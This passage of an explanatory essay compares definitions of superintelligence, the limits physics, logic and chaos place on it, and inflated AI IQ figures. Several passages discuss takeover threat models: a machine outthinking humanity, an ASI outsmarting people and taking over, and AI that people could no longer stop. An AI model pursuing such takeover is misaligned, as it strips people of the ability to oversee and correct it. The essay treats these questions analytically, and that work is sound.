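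Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that needs no date. Under it, a machine is an ASI if it performs practically as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence" and reject it, partly because it sets a higher, possibly much higher, bar. A machine could outperform every human organisation and still do better with human help. They also think the idea could mislead, because people would be far from obsolete even if they had no more thinking to contribute. People would still be needed to use the machine for things that people find worthwhile.

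A machine that was only as good as human experts, but in a broad range of fields at once, would fall below Google DeepMind's bar. It might never do anything that some specialist couldn't do, so it would not meet Good's definition. Yet no person is an expert in surgery, contract law and topology. Genewein and colleagues place such a machine between AGI and ASI and say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They are not troubled by such borderline cases because they treat intelligence as a continuum, based on a theoretical measure of average success over all computable tasks.

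### Better than anyone, or better than everyone

Some writers on AI risk want a still higher bar. They use "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine that could outthink humanity as a whole, and "moderate" or "weak" superintelligence for one that is only smarter than any individual. Bostrom's book has a similar progression. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a later part of the same discussion guide, machine intelligence first passes the human level, then the point where one system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and then reaches "strong superintelligence".

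| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The cleverest person | "Far" | All intellectual activities |
| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent person | Any margin | Intelligence in general |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent person | As far as that person is beyond a mouse | Intelligence in general |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | "Humans" | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
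| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Reliably, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Humanity as a whole | Overwhelmingly | Not specified |

The choice of threshold for superintelligence matters most for questions of control. A single machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person might well lose a conflict with billions of people who control the power stations and data centres. People could not count on winning if the machine could outthink all of them together.

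"Overwhelming" is an awkward grade of intelligence, though, because it depends on the world as well as on the machine. Good computer security makes a society harder to overwhelm, while a careless society might succumb to machines of fairly ordinary ability because there were so many of them or because people had already put them in charge of everything important. Individual humans have seized countries without being much cleverer than the people they ruled.

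### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrates each with Einstein in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. It might get from its first thoughts about spacetime to general relativity in an hour, roughly 88,000 times as fast as Einstein, who needed a decade. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, such as a team of Einsteins. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, as Einstein thought better than a person with an intellectual disability.

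Researchers disagree about whether speed should count as part of intelligence. Chalmers assumes that a machine that only speeds up becomes no more intelligent. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks also found it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in intelligence. He thought a superintelligence might instead owe its ability to a very large memory and a reliable way of finding things in it (Wilks 2019). Bostrom does count speed, and so does Google DeepMind's definition, which requires results in a tenth of the time. Much of this disagreement is about words, since a physicist who got through a decade of research every hour would change the world whether or not that speed counted as greater intelligence.

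Adding more minds usually helps less than making one mind faster. *Superintelligence 5*, the discussion guide's section on this chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. A group needs tasks it can divide, and its members spend time communicating. Its main advantage is that its members know different things and try different approaches, but one fast mind could vary its approach too. Bostrom expects the differences to matter less in the long run, because each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

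Quality, unlike speed and numbers, has no units, so it is hard to say how much more capable one mind is than another when they differ in quality. *Superintelligence 5* says it isn't obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor. Giella quotes a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine could be a thousand times faster than a person, or do the work of a thousand people, but it is unclear what it would mean for its ideas to be a thousand times better.

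### Whether quality is a difference in kind

The argument that quality of intelligence is separate from speed and numbers often begins with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster still wouldn't prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and neither would a million chimpanzees working together. So the human advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from speed or numbers. If evolution could produce a mind with this kind of advantage over chimpanzees, engineers might be able to produce one with the same kind of advantage over people.

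The physicist David Deutsch accepts the gap between chimpanzees and people but denies that there could be a similar gap between people and some greater intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. He models the argument on computers. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold, with chimpanzees below it and people above. A machine might think faster than a person and remember more, but people can add to their own speed and memory with paper and computers. Deutsch considers the belief that parts of the world are forever beyond human understanding little different from belief in the supernatural.

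The analogy has a weak point. Alan Turing proved that one machine can imitate every other machine of the same general type, but nobody has proved anything comparable about human understanding. With enough patience, a person could carry out any program by hand, even one that amounted to a superintelligent mind, and might still not understand what the program had discovered. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about computers in 1980, when he imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Deutsch could reply that the patient person would eventually understand the discovery, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

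Even if people are universal explainers, able to understand any explanation in principle, they might need unlimited time to do it. Somebody who checks one step of an explanation every second, day and night, needs about 32 years for a billion steps and 32,000 years for a trillion, so in practice that person can't finish the longer explanation. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, so it could exist even if Deutsch is right.

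Minds can differ in their methods as well as in speed and memory. A computer looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million needs about 500,000 steps on average if it reads from the top, but only about 20 if it keeps halving the list. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which came before the book, calls better architectures and learning algorithms "qualitative" advantages and suggests they may matter more than processing power. Deutsch has a good answer for some of these cases, since a person can learn the halving method too. His answer works less well for the way a brain learns from experience, because nobody can simply decide to replace it.

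Deutsch's argument, if sound, rules out minds whose ideas people could never grasp, however long they tried, but it doesn't limit how far ahead of people a machine could get in a year. An ASI in Google DeepMind's sense may not need to differ from people in kind, because most of the advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues list are matters of speed, memory and copying. Language models can already process several books in seconds, and an operator can duplicate an AI system together with everything it has learned.

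### Three test cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is the easiest case to judge. It can predict in minutes a structure that a laboratory might need months or years to determine, and even a very large group of experts with the tools of 2010 could not have kept up with it. But it is superhuman in only one domain, so it meets none of these definitions of superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name.

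A company of 50,000 people can do things that no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. But in 1998 Bostrom did not count companies as superintelligences, arguing that they aren't intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. Nobody can, for instance, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* adds that organisations are slow. If somebody steals chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops, one employee may try to stop the thief, but at that moment the rest of the company can help only through procedures it set up beforehand. A crowd can also lose to one exceptional person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players.

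Bostrom's later idea of a collective superintelligence probably doesn't include today's companies either. The definition on the EA Forum, which cites the 2014 book, requires a collective to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and today's companies are presumably among those systems. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a company of this size, if it consisted of experts, would be roughly what an ASI has to outperform.

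The definitions differ on whether a million copies of one human-level system would count as superintelligence. Suppose each copy is as capable as a median person and works at human speed. No single copy is AI+, and Chalmers treats growth in the number of artificial researchers as separate from growth in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say a single ASI may consist of millions of instances, so they would judge the copies by what they can do together. The copies could translate a large library very quickly. But a million people of median ability are no substitute for thirty thousand experts, and the copies might make no progress on a hard problem in physics.

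If one copy of an AI system masters tax law, the operator can duplicate it a hundred thousand times, whereas human lawyers have to train one by one. Copies can also share what they learn directly, without explaining it to each other. A million copies able to learn could therefore become a large and varied body of specialists.

It is harder to predict how much those specialists would achieve, because scientific progress doesn't grow in proportion to the number of researchers. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* informally estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a million extra researchers would produce much less than a million times the progress.

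Even with heavy losses of this kind, the copies' starting abilities make a large difference. A million copies that never rose above the median person would probably fall short of Google DeepMind's bar. But if each copy were an expert in every field and worked at ten times human speed, the million would do ten million expert-years of work in one year. That is more than thirty times the 300,000 expert-years that thirty thousand human experts would do in a decade. The copies could waste most of that effort and still probably qualify as an ASI.

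## Whether superintelligence would be godlike

An ASI in Google DeepMind's sense would outperform tens of thousands of experts at almost any task. Calling such a machine godlike might mean that it would know everything, that it could do anything, or only that its powers would look miraculous to people, as a video call would have looked to Isaac Newton. The last claim is much weaker, because a machine could amaze people without being all-knowing or all-powerful.

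### "God-like AI"

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) described a scenario that had dominated his thinking, in which a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly and holds complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability at well under 50%, but other futures felt much less real to him.

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, wrote about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April 2023. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that such AI "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth thought the abbreviation AGI understated the stakes. His definition, which the blog Prophecy Update (2023) reproduces, is a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world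 around it. This definition does not require the computer to be all-knowing or all-powerful. People also transform the world around them, so Hogarth's AI seems to be godlike mainly in comparison with people.

In the essay quoted by the forum post *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth also wrote about "evangelists of God-like AI", who hope that it will solve humanity's biggest problems. He understood why people want to believe this. His sister, a doctor, had died in 2015 of a brain cancer with no known cure.

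Enthusiasts can describe AI in equally grand terms. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi quote this line in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) as an example of sweeping visions of AGI. They trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, in which runaway machines eliminate humanity or people become like gods. They expect futures much messier than "stark visions of omnipotent AGI".

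In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Clifford Sosin calls AI "close to godlike" at filling the gaps between known facts in subjects such as coding and mathematics, where answers are fairly easy to check. He thinks most of what matters is harder to check.

### Room above the human level

The case for expecting godlike powers rests on three premises: intelligence can go far beyond the human level, greater intelligence brings greater power over the world, and no limit takes effect until far above the human level. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. For example, a mind might be far more intelligent than any person and still be unable to do much about earthquakes.

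Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, argue that human brains are nowhere near the limits of what physics allows. Their most concrete argument is about speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If a computer needed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, then at a billion operations a second it would do the work of a million spikes each second. That would make it 10,000 times faster than the neuron, so it could do a year's worth of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

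The answer depends directly on the assumed figure of 1,000. If a spike took a million operations in a row, the computer would be only ten times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 very generous, but it covers only conveying a spike's signal. It leaves out computing whether the neuron should fire, and they acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation that takes. They also assume that engineers can hard-wire much of the circuitry and already know which computation to run. The argument is therefore a rough estimate of what is physically possible and doesn't predict when anyone might build such a computer.

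Speed alone would not improve the quality of a machine's thinking, and François Chollet doubts that this quality has much room to improve. In posts that Smith quotes, Chollet rejects the idea that intelligence can grow without limit, and with it the talk of a "10,000 IQ". He treats intelligence as an efficiency, which has a maximum, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He grants that clever people aren't quite at the maximum and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get these from their tools.

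However, nobody has measured how close human intelligence is to maximum efficiency, and Chollet's argument doesn't establish whether the human figure is closer to 5% or 95%.

How far a superintelligence could outperform humans depends on the task. AI Impacts, a research group, compares three games in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Almost everybody learns as a child to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess left plenty of room for improvement on human play, and computers have been better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, no mind of any kind can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Draughts also used to leave room for improvement, but programmers have since solved it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) gives it as an example of a problem on which no further improvement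 is possible.

Mathematics has turned out to be more like chess. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, and Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. Smith suspects that Tao is no better at choosing a restaurant than any other fairly smart person, and that AI may never be much better either, which would make that task more like noughts and crosses.

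Smith also suggests a way machines could surpass people that Chollet's argument may miss. Some regularities, which Smith calls "cloud laws", could be too complicated for a person to grasp or explain to a colleague, but not for a machine that can hold huge amounts of data in memory. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse anyway. If plasma or economies also follow cloud laws, groups of people with ordinary computers couldn't match such a machine, because they can only share ideas they can explain to each other.

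### From intelligence to power

A large lead in intelligence matters only if it changes what a machine can do. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who dominated others through relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning. The example supports the claim that a small advantage can decide a conflict, but it is odd evidence for the power of intelligence, because neither side was more intelligent by nature.

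It fits better with the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distinguish intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People have changed very little biologically since prehistory, but their knowledge and tools now let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it. They expect AI to become ever more capable, and would prevent disaster by limiting the power people give it.

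This argument is weakest where a human partner has nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is already like this, since a player with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They expect few real-world tasks to become like chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. If many more tasks do become like chess, requiring people to approve every decision will slow the machine down without improving its decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem, and rely more on audits, monitoring and restricted access.

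Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also think that people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and infer that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible. AI Impacts suggests instead that a chief executive may gain less from extra intelligence than from something like charisma. It doubts that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

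In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics to explain why intelligence helps much more with some tasks than with others. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes thinking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from a little more intelligence. Particle physicists, for example, have more theories than they can test with their data, so a superintelligence might not do much better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

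Amodei expects the returns to intelligence to be large in biology. He thinks a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive most of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around some shortages in time, for instance by getting the accelerator built sooner. His factor of ten is an educated guess, and he has a commercial interest in AI. Still, the delay over CRISPR is evidence that biology has been held back by a lack of ideas as well as a lack of data.

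#### Whether growth would accelerate

Some versions of the argument also require intelligence to grow ever faster, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad is among the critics who find too little support for this premise, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Exponential growth increases a quantity by the same percentage every year, whereas in hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so that mathematically the quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Real systems usually run into obstacles long before then, and their growth levels off.

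*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives exact conditions for such a singularity when machines improve in successive generations. The total time across all generations must be finite, and the total gain in intelligence must be infinite. Chalmers's machines, each 10% more intelligent than the last and finished in half the time, meet both conditions.

Small changes to the assumptions remove the singularity. If every generation takes two years, even enormous gains can't produce one. There is also no singularity if the gains shrink fast enough, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out. Suppose the first redesign improves a system by half its starting level, and each later gain is half the one before. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, so the system never quite doubles its starting level. Researchers could not tell from a few successful rounds of self-improvement which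 pattern they were seeing, since, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes, early gains don't necessarily lead to sustained acceleration.

Thorstad's doubts apply mainly to a sudden leap to godlike powers, because a machine could also reach them through steadier growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. Operators could then run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The trend may not last that long, and it is uncertain how far extra computing power would lead to new abilities.

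### Limits near and far

Some limits already constrain people, so the premise that no limit constrains intelligence until far above the human level is false as stated. Genewein and colleagues call ASI "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list six kinds of limit on it: physics, logic, complexity, real time, the manipulation of matter, and ignorance.

Physics probably leaves the most room. It sets a maximum speed for signals, a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, a maximum rate of computation and a maximum amount of information that fits in a given space with a given energy. If Yudkowsky and Soares are even roughly right about transistors, brains are a long way from the limit on speed. But a very fast mind might notice delays even in signals travelling at the speed of light. Such a signal takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite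 side of the planet, which would feel like 11 minutes to a mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a human one.

The limits of logic apply to people and machines alike. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules that a computer could follow can prove every truth of arithmetic. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. These results rule out literal omniscience for any computer, but they haven't prevented people from doing a great deal of mathematics.

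Complexity theorists study how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the best general method takes twice as long for each item added. A computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Often, though, only the worst cases are this hard, and a good approximate answer takes far less work. Some of the limits are conjectures that could be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size in the worst case.

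People run into the other limits every day. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designer, unless somebody can simulate human bodies well enough to do without patients. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't exist in a finite space or with finite energy. Every mind also lacks a great deal of information about the present state of the world, and no instrument is perfectly precise.

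Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict from these limits whether an ASI could perform a particular feat. The speed of light directly limits how fast messages travel, so an ASI could not send one to Mars in one second. No law on the list limits human lifespan so directly. Curing ageing might take a few good discoveries, or it might involve so many interacting processes that the necessary trials would take centuries. The same uncertainty applies to simulating a full human brain and to restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. A confident prediction either way would require evidence about cells, brains or ecosystems.

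### How far ahead a superintelligence could see

Ignorance would limit a superintelligence's ability to know the future, an ability people have long attributed to gods. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos makes this impossible if measurements are even slightly imperfect, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather.

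If the errors double every *d* days, the forecast remains useful for *T* days, where

T = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

This is a version of the general formula in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025). Suppose errors double every two days and a superintelligence measures the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely as people do. Its errors need about ten more doublings to reach the same size, so it can forecast 10 × 2 = 20 days further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would require about 183 extra doublings, and so measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. An instrument that locates something to the nearest metre would have to locate it to within 10⁻⁵⁵ metres, and an atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide.

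The path of a pinball becomes unpredictable within seconds. According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks.

For the real weather, extra precision may buy even less than in the two-day example. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, argue that the smallest errors grow fastest, because clouds change within minutes or hours while large pressure systems last for days. They fitted a formula to data from an American forecasting model:

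T = (1 − E₀^0.63) ÷ 0.063

Here *E*₀ is the initial error as a fraction of the largest possible error. If that fraction is a tenth, the forecast loses all value after about 12 days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend this to just under 16 days, and even perfect initial measurements would add almost nothing more. A hurricane's strength is even harder to predict. *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* (Kieu, Cai and Fan, 2021) estimates that errors double every one to five hours, which limits forecasts to about 18 to 24 hours once a storm has reached its maximum intensity.

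However, estimates of such limits can be too low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts for 2020 matched the actual weather as closely as possible. Some of the adjusted forecasts stayed measurably better than ordinary ones for 33 days, about twice the conventional limit. Vonich and Hakim had to know the outcome to find the adjustments, and it is not known whether anyone can find them in advance. Part of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. The adjustments reduced its average error at ten days by 86%, but reduced a different model's error by at most 21%. The result suggests that a superintelligence might forecast large-scale weather about a month ahead, which is far less than Laplace's intellect could predict.

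Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Where neurons behave chaotically, small uncertainties typically grow large in less than a second, according to AI Impacts, so even an excellent simulation of a person's brain would soon diverge from the original. A superintelligence could still manipulate people using statistics and rules of thumb, as advertisers do, and might be much better at it than they are.

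### Power without omniscience

A machine that can't know everything could still be far more powerful than people. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit an ASI but argues that the ASI could still outsmart humanity and take over. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example, a general who can't forecast next month's weather can bring equipment for rain. Constant correction can also make up for a lack of foresight. AI Impacts gives the example of weather control by cloud seeding, which requires new decisions every day as the uncertainties grow.

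The known laws of physics and logic rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine, but they allow one whose powers look miraculous. It would be godlike only at tasks where it is possible to do much better than humans and there is enough data, time and material to do so. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that even at these tasks its inventions might look familiar, because they would be subject to the same physical laws as human designs.

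People also get used to miracles. Sosin thinks superintelligence has already arrived and most people didn't notice, and Smith observes that they still drive to work and sit in front of a computer. But a machine would pose the dangers that worried Hogarth if it were powerful enough that people could no longer stop it, even if it wasn't omnipotent and no longer amazed anyone.

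## What an IQ of 1,600, 10,000 or one million would mean

Some people who expect a machine to outperform humans at almost everything have used an IQ to describe how far ahead it would be. The best-known figures come from an investor, a blogger, a former Google executive and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made up his number to show that it would be useless.

### Where the numbers come from

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, forecast an IQ of 10,000 in a speech in Barcelona in February 2017. According to Total Telecom, Son assumed that the human brain has 30 billion neurons and expected a processor to have more transistors than that by 2018. He predicted that within 30 years it would have 30 times as many, and that computers would have an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for the average person. The Japan Times understood Son to mean that a single chip would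 reach this level.

Son's premises don't lead to that figure. If a chip with as many transistors as a brain has neurons had an IQ of 100, and IQ rose in proportion to the number of transistors, a chip with thirty times as many would have an IQ of 3,000. There is also no reason to expect IQ to rise this way, because a transistor is a simple switch, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others. Nvidia's B200 processor, from 2024, has 208 billion transistors, which on Son's reasoning would give it an IQ of nearly 700, but it can't do even simple arithmetic without software.

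The forecast also had a business purpose. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017) quotes Son on his purchase of the British chip designer: "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM." He was also setting up an investment fund of up to $100 billion at the time. Jennifer Belissent, a Forrester analyst who heard the speech, said his numbers were very dramatic and set the scene for a Marvel movie.

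By 2024 Son was using a multiple instead of an IQ. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial*, reports that Son foresaw an ASI 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person alive. In 2017 he had predicted a computer with 100 times the average person's IQ. If multiplying IQs made sense, 10,000 times the average would be one million, so his forecast had grown at least a hundredfold in seven years.

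The blogger Tim Urban had already used a higher figure than Son's first one in *The AI Revolution* (2015). In Urban's scenario, an AI reaches the level of a four-year-old child, produces a unified theory of physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. People call an IQ of 130 smart and one of 85 stupid, Urban writes, but "we don't have a word for an IQ of 12,952". He doesn't explain how he arrived at either number, and the precision of the IQ figure looks like a joke. He argued that people could no more grasp such a mind than a bumblebee could grasp Keynesian economics. The essay was popular, and the kottke.org post *Superintelligent AI, humanity’s final invention* repeated this part of it.

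The figure of 1,600 goes back at least to Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's experimental lab, Google X. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and Einstein's at 160. He said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, and that another tenfold improvement would mean an IQ of 1,600.

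The 155 probably comes from Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, which estimated a verbal IQ from five subtests of an older Wechsler test. Gawdat doesn't say what GPT-4 was ten times better at. If he meant IQ, and GPT-4 scored 155, then GPT-3.5 would have had an IQ of 15.5, lower than all but about one person in 110 million, even though it could write a passable school essay.

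In *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness*, an edited speech from May 2023, Gawdat (2023) attributes the figure of 1,600 to "some assumptions" about GPT-4 itself. Two years later, the analyst Bill Staikos speculated that GPT-5 might reach the same figure, according to IBTimes UK's *Is GPT-5 as Smart as Einstein?*

People seem to use an IQ of one million mainly as an illustration. In *The artificial intelligence conundrum* (2019), a thread on a philosophy forum, a pseudonymous user asked what a machine with such an IQ would think of a human. One person replied that it would respect people less than people respect bacteria. Another hoped it would treat people as "dumb little friends" and asked whether its IQ included the ability to learn moral concepts. They could not settle this from the number because nobody had said what such a machine could do.

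### The case for using them

Huge IQ figures can still correct the common mistake of picturing superintelligence as an Einstein, or somebody slightly cleverer. Gawdat begins by comparing ChatGPT with Einstein in the podcast, and with Elon Musk in a talk that *AInsights* describes. A score in the thousands makes it clear that he expects AI to go far beyond both men.

The best argument for such a picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2014 book. Yudkowsky thinks the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, and he warns against treating them as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might be smarter than people in the way that an average person is smarter than a beetle or a worm.

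In a passage that ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命* reprints in Japanese and English, Urban argues that if the whole range of human intelligence is narrow, people would have little warning before an AI passed Einstein. As the AI improved from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, people would see it as clever for an animal. When it reached the level of the village idiot, they would find it cute, but it would pass Einstein soon afterwards.

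IQ is in one respect a natural way to express this idea. One IQ point is a fifteenth of the standard deviation among people, so if people differ very little by the standards of minds in general, a point is a tiny unit. A much larger gap should then be an enormous number of points, just as the distance from London to Paris is an enormous number of millimetres. Einstein's supposed IQ of 160 is 60 points above the average of 100, and an IQ of 10,000 is 9,900 points above it. Son could therefore have said that superintelligence would be 165 times as far above the average person as Einstein was.

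Such a statement compares differences, so it requires equal steps but not a true zero, which makes it more defensible than "100 times smarter". It still assumes that all minds lie on one scale, and that a point of IQ means the same amount of ability at 5,000 as at 105. Psychologists have not established that the steps are equal even between 100 and 145. If Yudkowsky is right, his argument is a reason to expect a very large gap, but not a reason to choose 10,000 over 1,600 or one million.

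### How rare such a score would be

Because an IQ represents a person's rank, one way to interpret a giant score is to ask how many people would be needed before anyone reached it. On a bell curve, the share of people more than *z* standard deviations above the mean is, for large *z*, approximately

e^(−z²/2) ÷ (z × √(2π))

An IQ of 1,600 is (1,600 − 100) ÷ 15 = 100 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, the share of people at least z standard deviations above the mean is about e^(−z²/2) ÷ (z√(2π)) when z is large. For z = 100, this is e^(−5,000) ÷ 251, or about 10^(−2,173.9), so about one person in 10 to the power 2,174 would have an IQ of 1,600 or more.

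The highest IQ expected among the roughly 8 billion people alive today is about 195. Among everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 117 billion people, it is about 201. If every atom in the observable universe were a person, roughly 10⁸⁰ people in all, the highest expected score would still be only about 385.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People needed to expect one such score |
|---|---|---|
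| 195 | 6.3 | 8 billion |
| 1,600 (Gawdat) | 100 | 1 followed by about 2,174 zeros |
| 6,455 (Bostrom) | 424 | 1 followed by about 39,000 zeros |
| 10,000 (Son) | 660 | 1 followed by about 94,600 zeros |
| 12,952 (Urban) | 857 | 1 followed by about 159,400 zeros |
| 1,000,000 | 66,660 | 1 followed by about 965 million zeros |

At 3,000 digits to a page, the last number in the table would take more than 320,000 pages to print.

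Even these figures assume that the bell curve still describes people at such extremes, which it almost certainly doesn't. The curve has no end, but skull size, the brain's energy supply and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence. A population of 10^2,174 people would probably include many brains close to those limits and none far beyond them. On the curve, about one person in 10⁴⁰ has an IQ of 300. That person might be no more capable than someone whose rank corresponded to an IQ of 1,000 or 10,000, because all three would have brains close to the human limit.

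An AI isn't part of the human population, so its rarity among humans can't show how capable it is. Comparing it with a norm group can show at most that it outscored everyone in the group. If an AI outscored all 2,020 people in the WAIS-5 norm group, the equivalent rank would justify an IQ of about 149. If it outscored everyone alive, it would get about 195, whether it was slightly or vastly ahead of the best human.

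#### Counting points instead of ranks

A tester could try to get around this limit by ignoring ranks and counting how many standard deviations the machine's score is above the human average. Suppose people average 50 points on a test of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 10. A machine with full marks is five standard deviations above average, so it gets an IQ of 175. The tester then adds 950 questions that the machine can answer but no person can. The human average and standard deviation stay the same, while the machine's score rises to 1,050. It is now 100 standard deviations above average, so it gets an IQ of 1,600.

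With 6,550 extra questions the same machine would score 10,000, and with 666,550 it would score one million. It would be no more capable than before, and its score would depend on how many questions the tester wrote. If each extra question were to multiply two fifty-digit numbers within a second, an ordinary laptop that got every original question wrong could reach 1,600 by answering 1,050 of the extra ones.

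### "Times smarter"

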